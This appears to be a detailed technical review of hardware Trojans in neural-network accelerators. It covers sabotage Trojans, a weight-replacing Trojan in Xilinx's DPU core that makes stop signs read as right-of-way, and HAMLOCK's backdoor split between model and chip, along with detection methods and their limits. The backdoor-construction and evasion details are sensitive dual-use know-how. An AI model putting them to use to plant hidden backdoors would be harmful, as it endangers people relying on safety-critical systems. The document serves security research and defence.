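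Frman and colleagues used a software simulation to measure the loss of accuracy. They estimate that the Trojan would add about 0.4% to the chip's area and 0.3% to its power use. They didn't test transformers, and they expect the effect to vary when a chip stores weights with fewer bits. Shared hardware would again make it hard to single out the chosen weights. Warnecke and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing weights as the chip loads them.

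### Sabotage compared with targeted backdoors

Apart from the adversarial patch, the attacks in memory controllers and single layers mainly make a network less accurate. Unlike a targeted backdoor, they don't let the attacker choose which input gets which wrong answer.

Sabotage takes less knowledge than forcing a specific label, because almost any large disturbance will cause an error. If a classifier has 1,000 labels, 999 are wrong for any given image, and a saboteur can accept any of them. An attacker who wants one specific label has to know how a change affects the final scores. Clements and Lao calculated this from the weights, and Hu and colleagues designed their patch using similar networks.

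The supplier of the last layer has an easier task, because that layer's outputs are the scores. The last-layer Trojan of Ahmed and colleagues, for example, requires neither the model nor the training data. It is triggered by a counter and, depending on the mode, acts either on every fifth prediction or on the fifth and all later ones. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network on an FPGA board. The unaltered network's accuracy was 84.19%.

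| Change to the final scores | Every fifth prediction | Permanent from the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score of one class | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of one class | 83.29% | 78.84% |

The attacker can choose the label by raising one score, but this is not a backdoor as defined earlier, because the counter, not the image, determines when the attack happens.

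Active sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor because it lowers clean accuracy. A fall from 84% to 10% would be obvious after 20 labelled test images. For the smallest loss in the table, 0.9 percentage points, an owner would need about 6,600 labelled images before the loss was twice the typical random variation. If the Trojan acted on every thousandth prediction instead of every fifth, even its most damaging change would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A backdoor that works as intended doesn't lower clean accuracy at all, so testing more ordinary images wouldn't reveal it.

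Before it activates, a Trojan built for sabotage can be as well hidden as a backdoor. Ahmed and colleagues attacked a design tool that checks a circuit with a single input and resets it before each check, so the Trojan's counter never reaches the five it needs to activate.

An attacker can also make the damage gradual. The Trojans in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* alter sensitive weights little by little. On an FPGA, they eventually reduced a small network's accuracy to as low as 15.2%, a loss of up to 83.6 percentage points. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses*, a summary of that study, notes that a slow decline is much harder to detect than a sudden failure because the chip still appears to work. The owner might blame a dirty camera lens or a change in the lighting. Galil and colleagues expect that even after a sudden loss, a victim might suspect an attack but be unable to find its source.

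## A dormant Trojan in a commercial accelerator core (2023 to 2024)

A targeted backdoor depends on the weights of a particular model, but companies usually design accelerators before that model exists. Google's TPU and Apple's accelerator run whatever networks their users load. An attacker who alters such a chip at the design stage doesn't know which weights to change, and can't add a circuit after the chip is manufactured.

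Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem by splitting the attack into two parts. They built a dormant, programmable Trojan into the accelerator's design, then supplied the changes to the model once the chip was in use. They first described the attack in April 2023 and published a revised version in 2024.

The target was the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a commercial accelerator that Xilinx, now part of AMD, supplies as an IP core for its FPGAs. In the example attack, the DPU runs a traffic-sign recognition network in a self-driving car. A stop sign with a certain pattern on it makes the system report a right-of-way sign.

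### Four stages

| Stage | What happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The attacker adds a circuit that can replace incoming weights, with an empty list of replacements | Access to the accelerator's design before manufacture |
| Computing the backdoor | The attacker works out which weights to change and what their new values should be | The trained model and a few images |
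| Loading | The attacker writes the new values into the Trojan | Access to the device, in person or remotely |
| Execution | The chip replaces the weights each time it runs the model | The trigger pattern in front of the camera |

Until the third stage, the accelerator computes exactly what its specification requires. No image could activate the Trojan during factory tests, because it has no replacement weights yet. Most other Trojans escape detection only if testers never try the input that triggers them.

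Different people can carry out the stages without knowing the details of one another's work. A dishonest supplier might alter the core, for example, and a car workshop might load the backdoor years later during an inspection. Warnecke and colleagues also mention loading it through a remote update or by breaking into the car at night. An attacker could put the Trojan in every car that uses the core but load the backdoor into only a few, which would make the attack harder to discover.

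### An encrypted core that outsiders can alter

Xilinx publishes the DPU's source code on GitHub, encrypted under the IEEE 1735 standard. This standard lets a customer's design tools process a core without letting the customer read or copy it. Warnecke and colleagues cite two earlier studies of the standard and conclude that the encryption does not make it hard for an outsider to insert a Trojan, although in principle it should.

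Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues, in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice*, found mistakes in the standard's cryptography, the worst of which allowed them to recover a core's entire source code. Some of their attacks give the design tool a manipulated file and use its responses to learn something about the encrypted contents. CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) lists Trojans inserted into an encrypted core without its owner's knowledge among the possible consequences.

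In *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), Speith, Schweins and colleagues extracted the secret keys from the design tools of six major vendors. The Intel and Cadence tools took about an hour each, while the Xilinx tool, which had the strongest protection, took two weeks. With the keys, they could decrypt, change and re-encrypt any core protected for those tools. All six vendors acknowledged the findings and had made fixes or were working on them.

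Speith and colleagues argue that better cryptography can't solve the underlying problem. The tool runs on the customer's computer and has to decrypt the core to use it, so anyone who controls that computer can eventually get the decrypted design. The standard recommended building the same key into every copy of a tool, so extracting that key once exposed every core encrypted for that tool. IEEE (2023) has since replaced the 2014 edition they examined, but their argument applies to any scheme in which the tool decrypts the core on the customer's computer.

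Digital signatures would let a customer detect changes made to a core on its way from the vendor. Like bitstream authentication, they would not help against a dishonest vendor who inserts the Trojan before signing. Encryption makes that problem worse because it prevents the customer from inspecting the core for a Trojan.

### Replacing weights on their way into the chip

A processor on the same chip directs the DPU, which loads weights and inputs into its own buffer one slice at a time.

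In the version that Warnecke and colleagues used, the part of the buffer reserved for weights holds about 0.56 megabytes. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, the network in their hardware test, have about 14.7 million weights, which at one byte each would fill that space 26 times over. Storing a complete second model inside the Trojan would therefore be infeasible, so the attacker can change only a few weights.

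The Trojan is in the circuit that fills the buffer. It contains a list of memory addresses and a small store of replacement values. When the DPU reads from a listed address, the Trojan replaces selected parts of the incoming data with its own values. The multipliers then compute with the altered weights, but the copy in external memory is unchanged and still passes a hash check.

For simplicity, the Trojan replaces data in blocks of 16 bytes, even if only one of the 16 weights in a block has changed. Thirty changed weights therefore take up at most 480 bytes, and less if some share a block.

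This design avoids two difficulties that other attackers face. The Trojan changes the weights before they reach the shared multipliers, so the attacker does not need to account for how the chip schedules its calculations. The Trojan also needs no circuit to recognise the pattern on the stop sign, because the altered network recognises it.

The Trojan and the backdoor have separate triggers. A memory address triggers the Trojan every time the target model runs, regardless of the image, and the pattern on the sign triggers the backdoor. Since the network uses the altered weights for every image, its scores may differ slightly from the correct ones even for an ordinary stop sign.

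The Trojan's circuit checks the addresses that data comes from but not the data itself. Warnecke and colleagues describe the Trojan as dormant for every model except its target, but if the owner loaded a different model whose weights happened to be at the same addresses, it would presumably replace some of those weights too and might cause visible errors. A software update that moved the target model to other addresses could disable the attack. The researchers did not report testing either case.

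### Finding a small backdoor

The attacker wants to change as few weights as possible while keeping the network's normal answers for ordinary images. Warnecke and colleagues write this as

minimise ‖δ‖₀ so that, for every image x in F,

f_{θ+δ}(x) = y_s and f_{θ+δ}(x + T) = y_t

Here θ is the original weights, δ is the changes to them, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero changes. F is a set of stop-sign photographs, T is the trigger pattern, y_s is the label "stop" and y_t is the label "right of way". The two conditions are the ones that define any backdoor, applied to stop signs. Neither condition covers other traffic signs, so the researchers measured accuracy on the full test set afterwards.

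Finding the exact minimum would be very difficult in a network with millions of weights. Warnecke and colleagues instead let the optimiser trade the quality of the backdoor against the size of the changes:

minimise Σ [loss(f_{θ+δ}(x), y_s) + loss(f_{θ+δ}(x + T), y_t)] + λ‖δ‖_p, summed over the images in F

The loss grows as the network's answer gets further from the desired one. The last term penalizes the changes, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A larger λ gives a smaller backdoor but a lower success rate.

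They restricted the changes to the network's last layer, which turns the outputs of 1,024 neurons into a score for each type of sign. They also designed the trigger pattern to produce an unusually high output from one of those neurons. To choose the neuron, they placed the pattern on an empty image and calculated how strongly each neuron reacted to small changes in the pattern's pixels:

a_j = Σ |∂n_j / ∂t_i|, summed over all pixels t_i of the pattern

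They then picked the neuron n_j with the highest total. A neuron that already responds strongly to the pattern needs little change to the weights.

One neuron can be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 5 for "right of way". The chosen neuron outputs 0.1 for an ordinary stop sign and 6 for one with the pattern. If the attacker raises the weight between this neuron and "right of way" by 1, an ordinary stop sign scores 5.1 for "right of way", and the network still answers "stop". A sign with the pattern scores 11, so the network reports a right-of-way sign. In the researchers' results, most of the changed weights also fed into the target label's score.

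The attacker doesn't need the original training data. Warnecke and colleagues used 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their city. After the optimisation, they sorted the changes from largest to smallest, applied them one at a time until the backdoor worked on 90% of unseen images, and discarded the remaining changes.

### Three ways to penalise changes

The value of p in the penalty determines whether the optimiser tends to make a few large changes or many small ones. For example, it might get the same effect by changing one weight by 0.8 or 16 weights by 0.05 each.

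| Penalty | How to calculate it | One change of 0.8 | Sixteen changes of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the changed weights | 1 | 16 |
| L1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L2 | Add up their squares and take the square root | 0.8 | 0.2 |

L0 strongly favours the single large change because it doesn't penalise size. L2 favours many small changes. L1 penalises both equally, so it concentrates the changes on the weights where each unit of change has the most effect.

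An L0 penalty, which counts the changed weights, seems the obvious choice for a Trojan with little memory. It is harder to optimise because a count jumps from 0 to 1, leaving the optimiser no slope to follow. Warnecke and colleagues got around this by attaching an adjustable on-off switch to each weight. The resulting backdoors were very small. With a pattern that covered 4% of the image, changing three weights was enough for a 90% success rate.

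### How quantization turns three changes into 43,739

The DPU stores weights as 8-bit integers, and this quantization ruins the L0 solution. The step size between neighbouring integers depends on the smallest and largest weights. In the earlier example, where the weights lay between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.5 became the integer 63. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 3, the range doubles, so the step size doubles too, and the unchanged weight of 0.5 is stored as 31.

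The same happens to almost all the other weights in the layer. The attacker changed three weights, but the quantized model differs from the original in 43,739 places, and the Trojan would have to replace all of them. L1 and L2 kept the individual changes small enough that quantization did not affect the other weights.

The table gives the number of weights changed to reach a 90% success rate, measured before quantization. The comparison method, by Liu and colleagues, also amplifies one neuron but places no limit on the number of changes. For L1, L2 and Liu's method, the number was the same after quantization.

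| Network | Share of image covered by trigger | Liu's method | L0 | L0 after quantization | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 4% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 12 |
| AlexNet, traffic signs | 2.25% | 860 | 19 | 174,093 | 654 | 713 |
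| VGG-13, traffic signs | 2.25% | 2,018 | 7 | 173,684 | 564 | 758 |
| VGG-19, traffic signs | 2.25% | 1,366 | 10 | 176,118 | 499 | 905 |
| Face recognition | 7% | 180 | 4 | 10,606,853 | 5 | 341 |

L1 gave the smallest usable backdoor in every row. Enlarging the trigger pattern from 1% to 6.25% of the image cut the number of L1 changes from 617 to 7, since a larger pattern can excite the chosen neuron more strongly. However, a larger sticker is easier for a person to notice.

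The size of the backdoor doesn't depend in any simple way on the size of the network. The face-recognition network has more than 10 million weights in its last layer and needed only five changes, while AlexNet needed 654. An attacker who designs the Trojan before knowing the model would have to guess how much storage to include.

An attacker might also be able to lower the L0 count of 43,739, which comes from the standard settings of Xilinx's quantization tool. With those settings, the tool picks a new range for the altered model. An attacker could instead keep the original range and cap the few large weights at its upper limit, although that might weaken the backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that future attacks could take quantization into account when computing the backdoor.

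### The traffic-sign test

For the hardware test, the researchers ran the altered DPU on a Xilinx FPGA board. They chose the L1 backdoor for VGG-16 with the largest trigger pattern, which covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 200 by 200 image. This was the easiest of the traffic-sign cases, with only seven changes needed before quantization.

| | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
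| Original network before quantization | 97.43% | – |
| Original network, quantized | 94.49% | – |
| Quantized network with 30 replaced weights | 94.42% | 78.15% |

Quantization alone lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the backdoor lowered it by another 0.07. The test set contained roughly 6,300 images, so 0.07 points is about four images. An owner who expects some loss from quantization would have no reason to suspect an attack.

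Quantization also weakened the backdoor. Seven changes no longer gave a 90% success rate, so the researchers tried up to 100. The success rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes, and they chose 30 as a good compromise between success rate and circuit size.

With 30 replaced weights, the system still read about one in five of the altered stop signs correctly. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign, so the attack could succeed on some and fail on others. The outcome would depend on how the car's software combines the readings, but the experiment tested only single images. The researchers also report no test with a real sticker on a real sign, where distance, lighting and viewing angle would change how the pattern looks to the camera.

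The Trojan increased the size of the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no clock cycles, so predictions took as long as before. The original DPU uses 37,379 LUTs, and 0.24% of that would be about 90. The last-layer Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues tested increased LUT use by up to 6.71% in a small accelerator for handwritten digits and 2.50% in a larger one for CIFAR-10. The DPU's increase is smaller partly because the DPU is a bigger circuit, especially in the largest configuration, which Warnecke and colleagues used.

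The 0.24% does not include a separate interface for programming the Trojan, which a complete attack might need. The researchers instead loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's bitstream.

### Thirty weights out of how many?

Warnecke and colleagues report that the backdoor changes 0.069% of the model's parameters (its weights and the constants added to each weighted sum). That percentage appears to refer to the last layer only. Thirty divided by 43,739, the number of values that changed in the quantized L0 backdoor, is 0.069%.

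The size of the last layer supports this reading. It connects 1,024 neurons to 43 types of traffic sign, so it has 44,032 weights and 43 added constants. The total of 44,075 is only slightly above 43,739. The other three traffic-sign networks have 4,096 neurons at that point, and their L0 counts are about four times as high.

VGG-16's convolutional layers alone have about 14.7 million weights, so the 30 replaced weights are at most about 0.0002% of the network's weights. The error makes the attack seem to change a far larger share of the network than it does. But the number of replaced weights matters more to the attacker than the percentage, since it determines how much memory the Trojan needs.

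### Is the attacker realistic?

The attacker has to compromise the accelerator's design, obtain the trained model and then reach the device again to load the backdoor. Each step is plausible on its own, but few attackers could manage all three. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, but argue that states and multinational corporations have the necessary resources. They point to military and aerospace systems as likely targets. A state might also infiltrate the company that supplies the core or pressure it into cooperating, as Clements and Lao suggested for foundries.

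A harder objection is that an attacker with access to the device and the model might not need a Trojan, because they could replace the model file with a backdoored one. The Trojan is worth the extra effort only if the owner checks the file, for instance by comparing its hash with a trusted value, or if other safeguards prevent the attacker from changing it. A well-protected military system might have such protections, but a car whose software never verifies its model would be easier to attack through the file.

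In the FPGA test, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the backdoor with a new bitstream. An attacker who can do that can also add the whole Trojan at the same time, without compromising the core years in advance. They note this possibility, which makes the attack on an FPGA easier than their four stages suggest and means that advance insertion matters mainly for ASICs.

Obtaining the model may take considerable work. Xilinx's software stores a quantized model in a proprietary format and arranges the weights in an order that suits the accelerator. The researchers had to reverse-engineer both the format and the order before they could tell which stored bytes to replace. For their test, they also had the original, unquantized model. An attacker who extracted a model from a device would have only the quantized version, and Warnecke and colleagues expect this to reduce the accuracy and the success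 rate.

### From FPGAs to ASICs

Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack would carry over easily to ASICs, mainly because Google's TPU has a similar architecture. The TPU also loads weights from external memory before multiplying them, so a circuit at that point could replace some of them in the same way.

The replacement circuit would probably transfer to an ASIC, but the loading stage is less certain to. An FPGA receives its bitstream each time it starts, and the replacement weights can arrive with it. An ASIC has no bitstream, so the Trojan would need memory that the attacker can write to after manufacture. Warnecke and colleagues imagine a programming interface known only to the attacker.

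Such an interface would add circuitry not counted in the 0.24%, and a careful reviewer of the design might ask what it is for. If the memory loses its contents when powered off, the attacker would also have to reload the weights at every start, probably with software on the device. A defender could find that software even if the Trojan stayed hidden. Memory that keeps its contents would avoid this but might be harder to explain in an accelerator that doesn't otherwise need it.

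Later work supports part of the idea. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Bhuekar has shown that hidden instructions can trigger changes to individual bits of a model's parameters in accelerators built with Gemmini, a tool that generates accelerator designs. An accelerator already receives a constant stream of instructions, so an extra one might attract less attention than a separate interface.

### What happens when the model changes

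The replacement weights come from one version of a model, but companies update their models, so Warnecke and colleagues tested how well the backdoors survive fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model slightly). They fine-tuned three of the traffic-sign networks for 20 rounds on about 4,400 images and inserted the old backdoor after each round. They report average success rates between 79% and 92%, depending on the network and the method, compared with a target of 90% before fine-tuning.

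The backdoor probably survives because it depends on one neuron's strong reaction to the pattern, and a little extra training does not remove that reaction. However, the three networks were AlexNet, VGG-13 and VGG-19, not the VGG-16 used in the hardware test. The researchers appear to have run these tests in software, so the results may not include the further losses that quantization caused on the DPU.

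A Trojan that identifies its target by the weights' exact values would stop working after even a small update to them. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing only the most significant bits, which fine-tuning is less likely to change. The Trojan on the FPGA board checks addresses instead, so such an update would not stop it. But it replaces weights in blocks of 16, so it would also overwrite up to 15 updated weights in each block with their old values.

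If the owner replaces the model with an entirely new one, the attacker has to obtain the new model, compute another backdoor and gain access to the device again, which Warnecke and colleagues call cumbersome. But the circuit would still be in every product that uses the altered core, so the attacker could try again with each new model while those products remained in use.

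## HAMLOCK: a backdoor divided between model and chip (2025 to 2026)

The attacker who alters a commercial accelerator core has to reach the device again after deployment, because the model does not yet exist when the Trojan goes into the design. Amgain and colleagues consider an attacker who has the model and the chip design at the same time and can put part of the backdoor in each. They first described this attack, HAMLOCK, in 2025, revised the paper in March 2026, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August.

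### Recognition in the model, the wrong answer in the chip

A backdoor has to detect its trigger and then produce the attacker's label. In a conventional backdoor, the model's weights do both, but in HAMLOCK the model only detects the trigger and the chip changes the output.

The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel square in a corner of the image. The attacker changes the weights of up to three neurons so that they give unusually high outputs when the square is present. These outputs have little influence on the rest of the network, so the model still labels the image correctly. A small circuit in the chip monitors these neurons and, when their outputs are high enough, activates another circuit that raises the score of the attacker's label above the others.

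Suppose the attacker's label is "cat" and someone adds the square to a photograph of a dog. The model classifies the photograph as "dog" on an ordinary computer but as "cat" on the altered chip. The model and the chip together meet the two conditions that define a backdoor, but the model alone does not.

The simplest version uses one neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels directly. The attacker sets the neuron's weights so that only pixels in the trigger's position affect it. In an invented example with three pixels, the neuron has weights 2, −1 and 2 and an added constant of −3.5. A trigger with brightness values 1, 0 and 1 gives a sum of 0.5. A white corner (1, 1, 1) gives −0.5 and a grey one (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives −2, so only values close to the trigger's give a positive sum.

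Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who inspected the first layer neuron by neuron might find this neuron. Their other version uses three neurons in randomly chosen layers, and the chip acts only if all three outputs are high. Neurons deeper in the network don't receive the pixels directly, so some ordinary images may also produce high outputs. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare. If each neuron's output were high for 5% of ordinary images, independently of the others, all three would be high for only about 1 in 8,000.

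### Why the chip needs to check only a few bits

The tested models store numbers in a standard 32-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the number's rough size, as a power of two), and the other 23 give the number's digits.

| Neuron's output | Sign bit | Stored exponent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 126 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 126 |
| 3 | 0 | 128 |
| 40 | 0 | 132 |

If ordinary images never push a neuron above 3 and the trigger pushes it to 40, a circuit can detect the trigger by checking whether the exponent is above 130, ignoring the other 24 bits. If the dividing line is zero, as in the three-pixel example, the circuit needs only the sign bit. It would presumably have to read that bit before ReLU, because the zeros that ReLU outputs have the same sign bit as positive numbers.

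The three-neuron version therefore checks 24 bits in total. Recognising a single recorded image in one of Clements and Lao's networks could involve comparing 720 numbers. Amgain and colleagues cite a Trojan that compares 72 bits of the input image with a stored pattern. Its circuit grows with the size of the trigger, while HAMLOCK's stays the same size because the model has already reduced the pattern to one or a few numbers.

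An ordinary poisoned model doesn't provide as clear a signal. Amgain and colleagues trained one on images with the trigger and a wrong label, then examined its neurons individually. The outputs for ordinary and triggered images overlapped, so no single neuron reliably distinguished the two. The network had learned to respond to the trigger, but a circuit would have to combine the outputs of many neurons to detect that response, which would make it larger and easier to find.

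The chip changes the answer by adding a fixed amount to the exponent of the target label's score. Each 1 added to the exponent doubles the score, so adding 4 turns 1.5 into 24. A negative score would become more negative, and the paper does not explain how the circuit would handle this case.

The number format also limits what the results show, because many small devices use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. A circuit might be able to check an integer's highest bits instead, but Amgain and colleagues report no tests on quantized models. Quantization weakened the backdoor that Warnecke and colleagues loaded into the commercial core.

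### How the altered model reaches the victim

Amgain and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a company that can't train its own model downloads one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The attacker has already tuned the neurons, and the repository's scans find nothing wrong. The company then sends the model to a dishonest manufacturer, which builds it into a device and adds the circuits. A hash check wouldn't help, because the published file already contains the altered weights. The attack works only if the attacker, alone or with an accomplice, controls both the uploaded model and the manufacturer, and the victim chooses both.

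In the other scenario, the company trains its own model and sends it to the manufacturer, which changes the weights and adds the circuits. This takes only one dishonest party, and the company has no reason to scan a model it made itself. The company still has the original file to compare against, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from the finished device. That claim is more convincing for a chip that stores its weights internally. If the company could load its own copy, doing so would remove the tuned neurons and the attack would presumably fail.

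The attacker needs the network's structure, all its weights and a few ordinary images, which a hardware supplier might receive anyway to check the device. In a test of the three-neuron version on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with five images and 98% of the time with 500. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time when all the images showed the same kind of object.

The circuit also has to be where the chip computes the chosen neurons. In an accelerator built for one fixed model, the designer knows where that is. A general-purpose accelerator reuses its multipliers, so the attacker must also control the software that assigns calculations to them. Amgain and colleagues say this would take minimal effort, but they report no experiment that tests it.

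HAMLOCK's attacker needs the model much earlier than the commercial-core attacker does, but never has to return to the device. However, HAMLOCK changes the model's weights, while the commercial-core attack leaves the model file intact. HAMLOCK is also less adaptable, because a new model from a clean source would not contain the tuned neurons.

### Success rate, clean accuracy and overhead

The tests used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table's single-neuron results are for the version of the attack that tunes the weights to suit a fixed trigger. Arrows show clean accuracy before and after the change to the model.

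| Images and network | Clean accuracy, one neuron | Attack success, one neuron | Clean accuracy, three neurons | Attack success, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 98.9% → 98.5% | 100% | 99.1% → 99.1% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 94.7% → 93.7% | 100% | 98.0% → 97.1% | 96.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.0% → 93.3% | 100% | 97.8% → 97.5% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.9% → 91.2% | 100% | 92.9% → 91.1% | 93.6% |
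| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.9% → 91.8% | 100% | 92.9% → 91.6% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 71.6% → 69.0% | 100% | 71.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.6% → 63.0% | 100% | 65.6% → 64.8% | 97.0% |

Without the altered chip, the models gave the attacker's label for at most 0.6% of triggered images. A variant that mainly adjusts the trigger pattern to suit the neuron also succeeded every time with the altered chip and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

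Accuracy falls only slightly on the simpler tasks but by 2.6 points on ImageNet, which means 1,300 more errors on its standard set of 50,000 validation images. A company that trained the model itself could notice this drop, although it might blame it on converting the model for the chip. Someone who downloaded the altered model might have no earlier accuracy figure for comparison.

Using more neurons made the multi-neuron attack more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 74% with one neuron in a random layer to 97.7% with nine neurons in separate layers. Although every neuron has to respond, each extra one probably lets the attacker set lower thresholds without causing more false alarms. Clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%.

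Amgain and colleagues used commercial design software to estimate the size of the circuits in a 45-nanometre process. The Trojan takes up about 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, regardless of the network, so the fraction of the accelerator's area it occupies depends on the accelerator's size.

| Accelerator | Area without Trojan (µm²) | Added area, one / three neurons | Power without Trojan (mW) | Added power, one / three neurons |
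|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.6 | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.7 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | Under 0.01% / under 0.01% | 186.7 | Under 0.01% / 0.01% |

The VGG-16 accelerator is the smallest, although VGG-16 is a far larger network than LeNet, because its design reuses the same circuits heavily.

The researchers did not manufacture a chip, so the success rates presumably come from simulating the circuits' effect. They also added the trigger to the images digitally. The square covers about 0.02% of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, and a camera might not reproduce something so small accurately.

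The hardware can also combine triggers. In one experiment, the chip changed the answer only when squares appeared in both bottom corners. The success rate was 100% for the pair and 0% for either square alone. Amgain and colleagues suggest that a counter could delay activation until a car had driven a certain distance, but they didn't test this.

### Testing the model and the whole system

Amgain and colleagues compared HAMLOCK with the Data-Free Backdoor Attack (DFBA), a conventional backdoor that lies entirely in the model's weights. They first used two methods that test a whole model. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that sends many images to the same label, and MNTD trains a second network to recognise altered models. Neither method detected HAMLOCK in any trial, but they didn't detect DFBA either, so this result does not show that dividing the backdoor made it harder to find.

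The other methods try to detect triggered images. IBD-PSC and TED inspect how the model processes each image, while STRIP and BBCaL need only the model's inputs and outputs. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | HAMLOCK, model alone | HAMLOCK, model and altered chip | DFBA |
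|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | 0.47–0.50 | Not tested | 0.98–1.00 |
| TED | 0.47–0.51 | Not tested | 0.89–0.99 |
| STRIP | 0.47–0.60 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.48–0.63 |
| BBCaL | 0.49–0.58 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.40–0.50 |

The results of two detection methods, IBD-PSC and TED, are the best evidence that dividing the attack gives it an advantage. Both detected the conventional backdoor well but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK. The model they examined still labelled the triggered images correctly, so the methods weren't necessarily faulty. Amgain and colleagues did not run them on the whole system because a user normally can't see the values inside a finished chip.

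Only STRIP and BBCaL were tested on the whole system, where the triggered images did receive wrong labels. Both failed to detect HAMLOCK, but they also largely missed DFBA, so the result shows that these two methods were poor at finding this kind of small trigger. A better test of the complete device might still find HAMLOCK.

Attempts to clean the model also failed. After fine-tuning, pruning (removing neurons that seem unimportant) and several related methods, the single-neuron attack still worked every time on the altered chip, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89.5% of the time. Even fine-tuning on examples with the trigger did not remove the backdoor, because the model already labels those images correctly and the training has no mistake to correct.

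### Is the Trojan undetectable?

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware Trojan "undetectable" in their abstract, but they did not run any hardware tests. They argue that testing the chip's logic would fail because a neural network has too many possible internal states for a tester to find the rare one that activates the Trojan. They also argue that measuring the chip's power use would fail because the Trojan's effect is smaller than the normal variation between chips.

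Earlier research, some of it by HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia, suggests that both arguments need testing. *MERO*, which Bhunia co-wrote, presents a way to generate test inputs that repeatedly produce rare conditions inside a circuit, making a hidden Trojan more likely to activate. That doesn't show that the method would work on a neural network, where three neurons in different layers might have to respond at once. A delay counter would make the search even harder.

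On power use, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, another paper with Bhunia as an author, compared different regions of the same chip. Manufacturing differences tend to raise or lower the current in all regions together, whereas a Trojan raises it in only one. The measure is

S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁

where I₁ and I₂ are the currents in the two regions. Suppose a clean chip draws 10 milliamps in one region and 8 in the other, so S is 0.2. A chip that draws 10% more everywhere has currents of 11 and 8.8, and S is still 0.2. A Trojan that adds 0.2 milliamps to the second region of the first chip lowers S to 0.18.

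This method can detect a Trojan even when it is very small. In simulations of two circuits, it detected about 94% and 93% of chips with a Trojan that took up less than 0.01% of the area, and it wrongly flagged 0.9% and 2.3% of clean chips. On real FPGAs, it identified both altered chips in a group of ten. The Trojan in those chips took up 0.08% of the area, the same share as the single-neuron version of HAMLOCK in the VGG-16 accelerator.

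The comparison has limits, since the circuits were simple and the researchers had clean chips from which to set the threshold. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra explain in *MERS* that in a chip with a billion transistors, a Trojan of a few gates might change the current by billionths of an amp or less against a background of tens of amps, which they consider practically impossible to measure directly. They instead choose test inputs that increase activity in a possible Trojan and reduce it elsewhere, which greatly improved sensitivity in simulation. Amgain and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that the HAMLOCK Trojan is practically impossible to detect.

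Microscopy can look for Trojans without power measurements. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared images of manufactured chips with their original layouts. According to Electronics For You, they found every modification in chips made with 90, 65 and 40-nanometre processes, but had more difficulty at 28 nanometres. HAMLOCK's circuits were designed for 45 nanometres, within the range where the method worked. The comparison requires a trustworthy layout, however. It could expose a foundry that altered someone else's design, but not a supplier that put the Trojan in the layout, because the chip and the layout would match.

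Bhunia told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that an effective defence could combine checks of the finished silicon with monitoring of the model's internal behaviour during use. Bhunia also expects the trigger-detection method to carry over to large language models, and the team is working on attacks against them. The published experiments cover only image classifiers.

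### Backdoors that appear only when the model runs

*Hu-Fu* divided an attack between a model and a chip before HAMLOCK did. Its circuit switches off some of the model's weights, leaving a smaller network that behaves differently. Li and colleagues also tested the attack on faces from YouTube videos, where it swapped two people's identities in 100% of cases while the full network kept its normal accuracy. The smaller network had learned the wrong answers, so they were hidden in the model's weights, whereas HAMLOCK's model contains none.

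Amgain and colleagues criticise *Hu-Fu* for often needing someone to activate it through a physical wire. Li and colleagues describe the wire as only the simplest option and say the supplier could build in a more complicated trigger.

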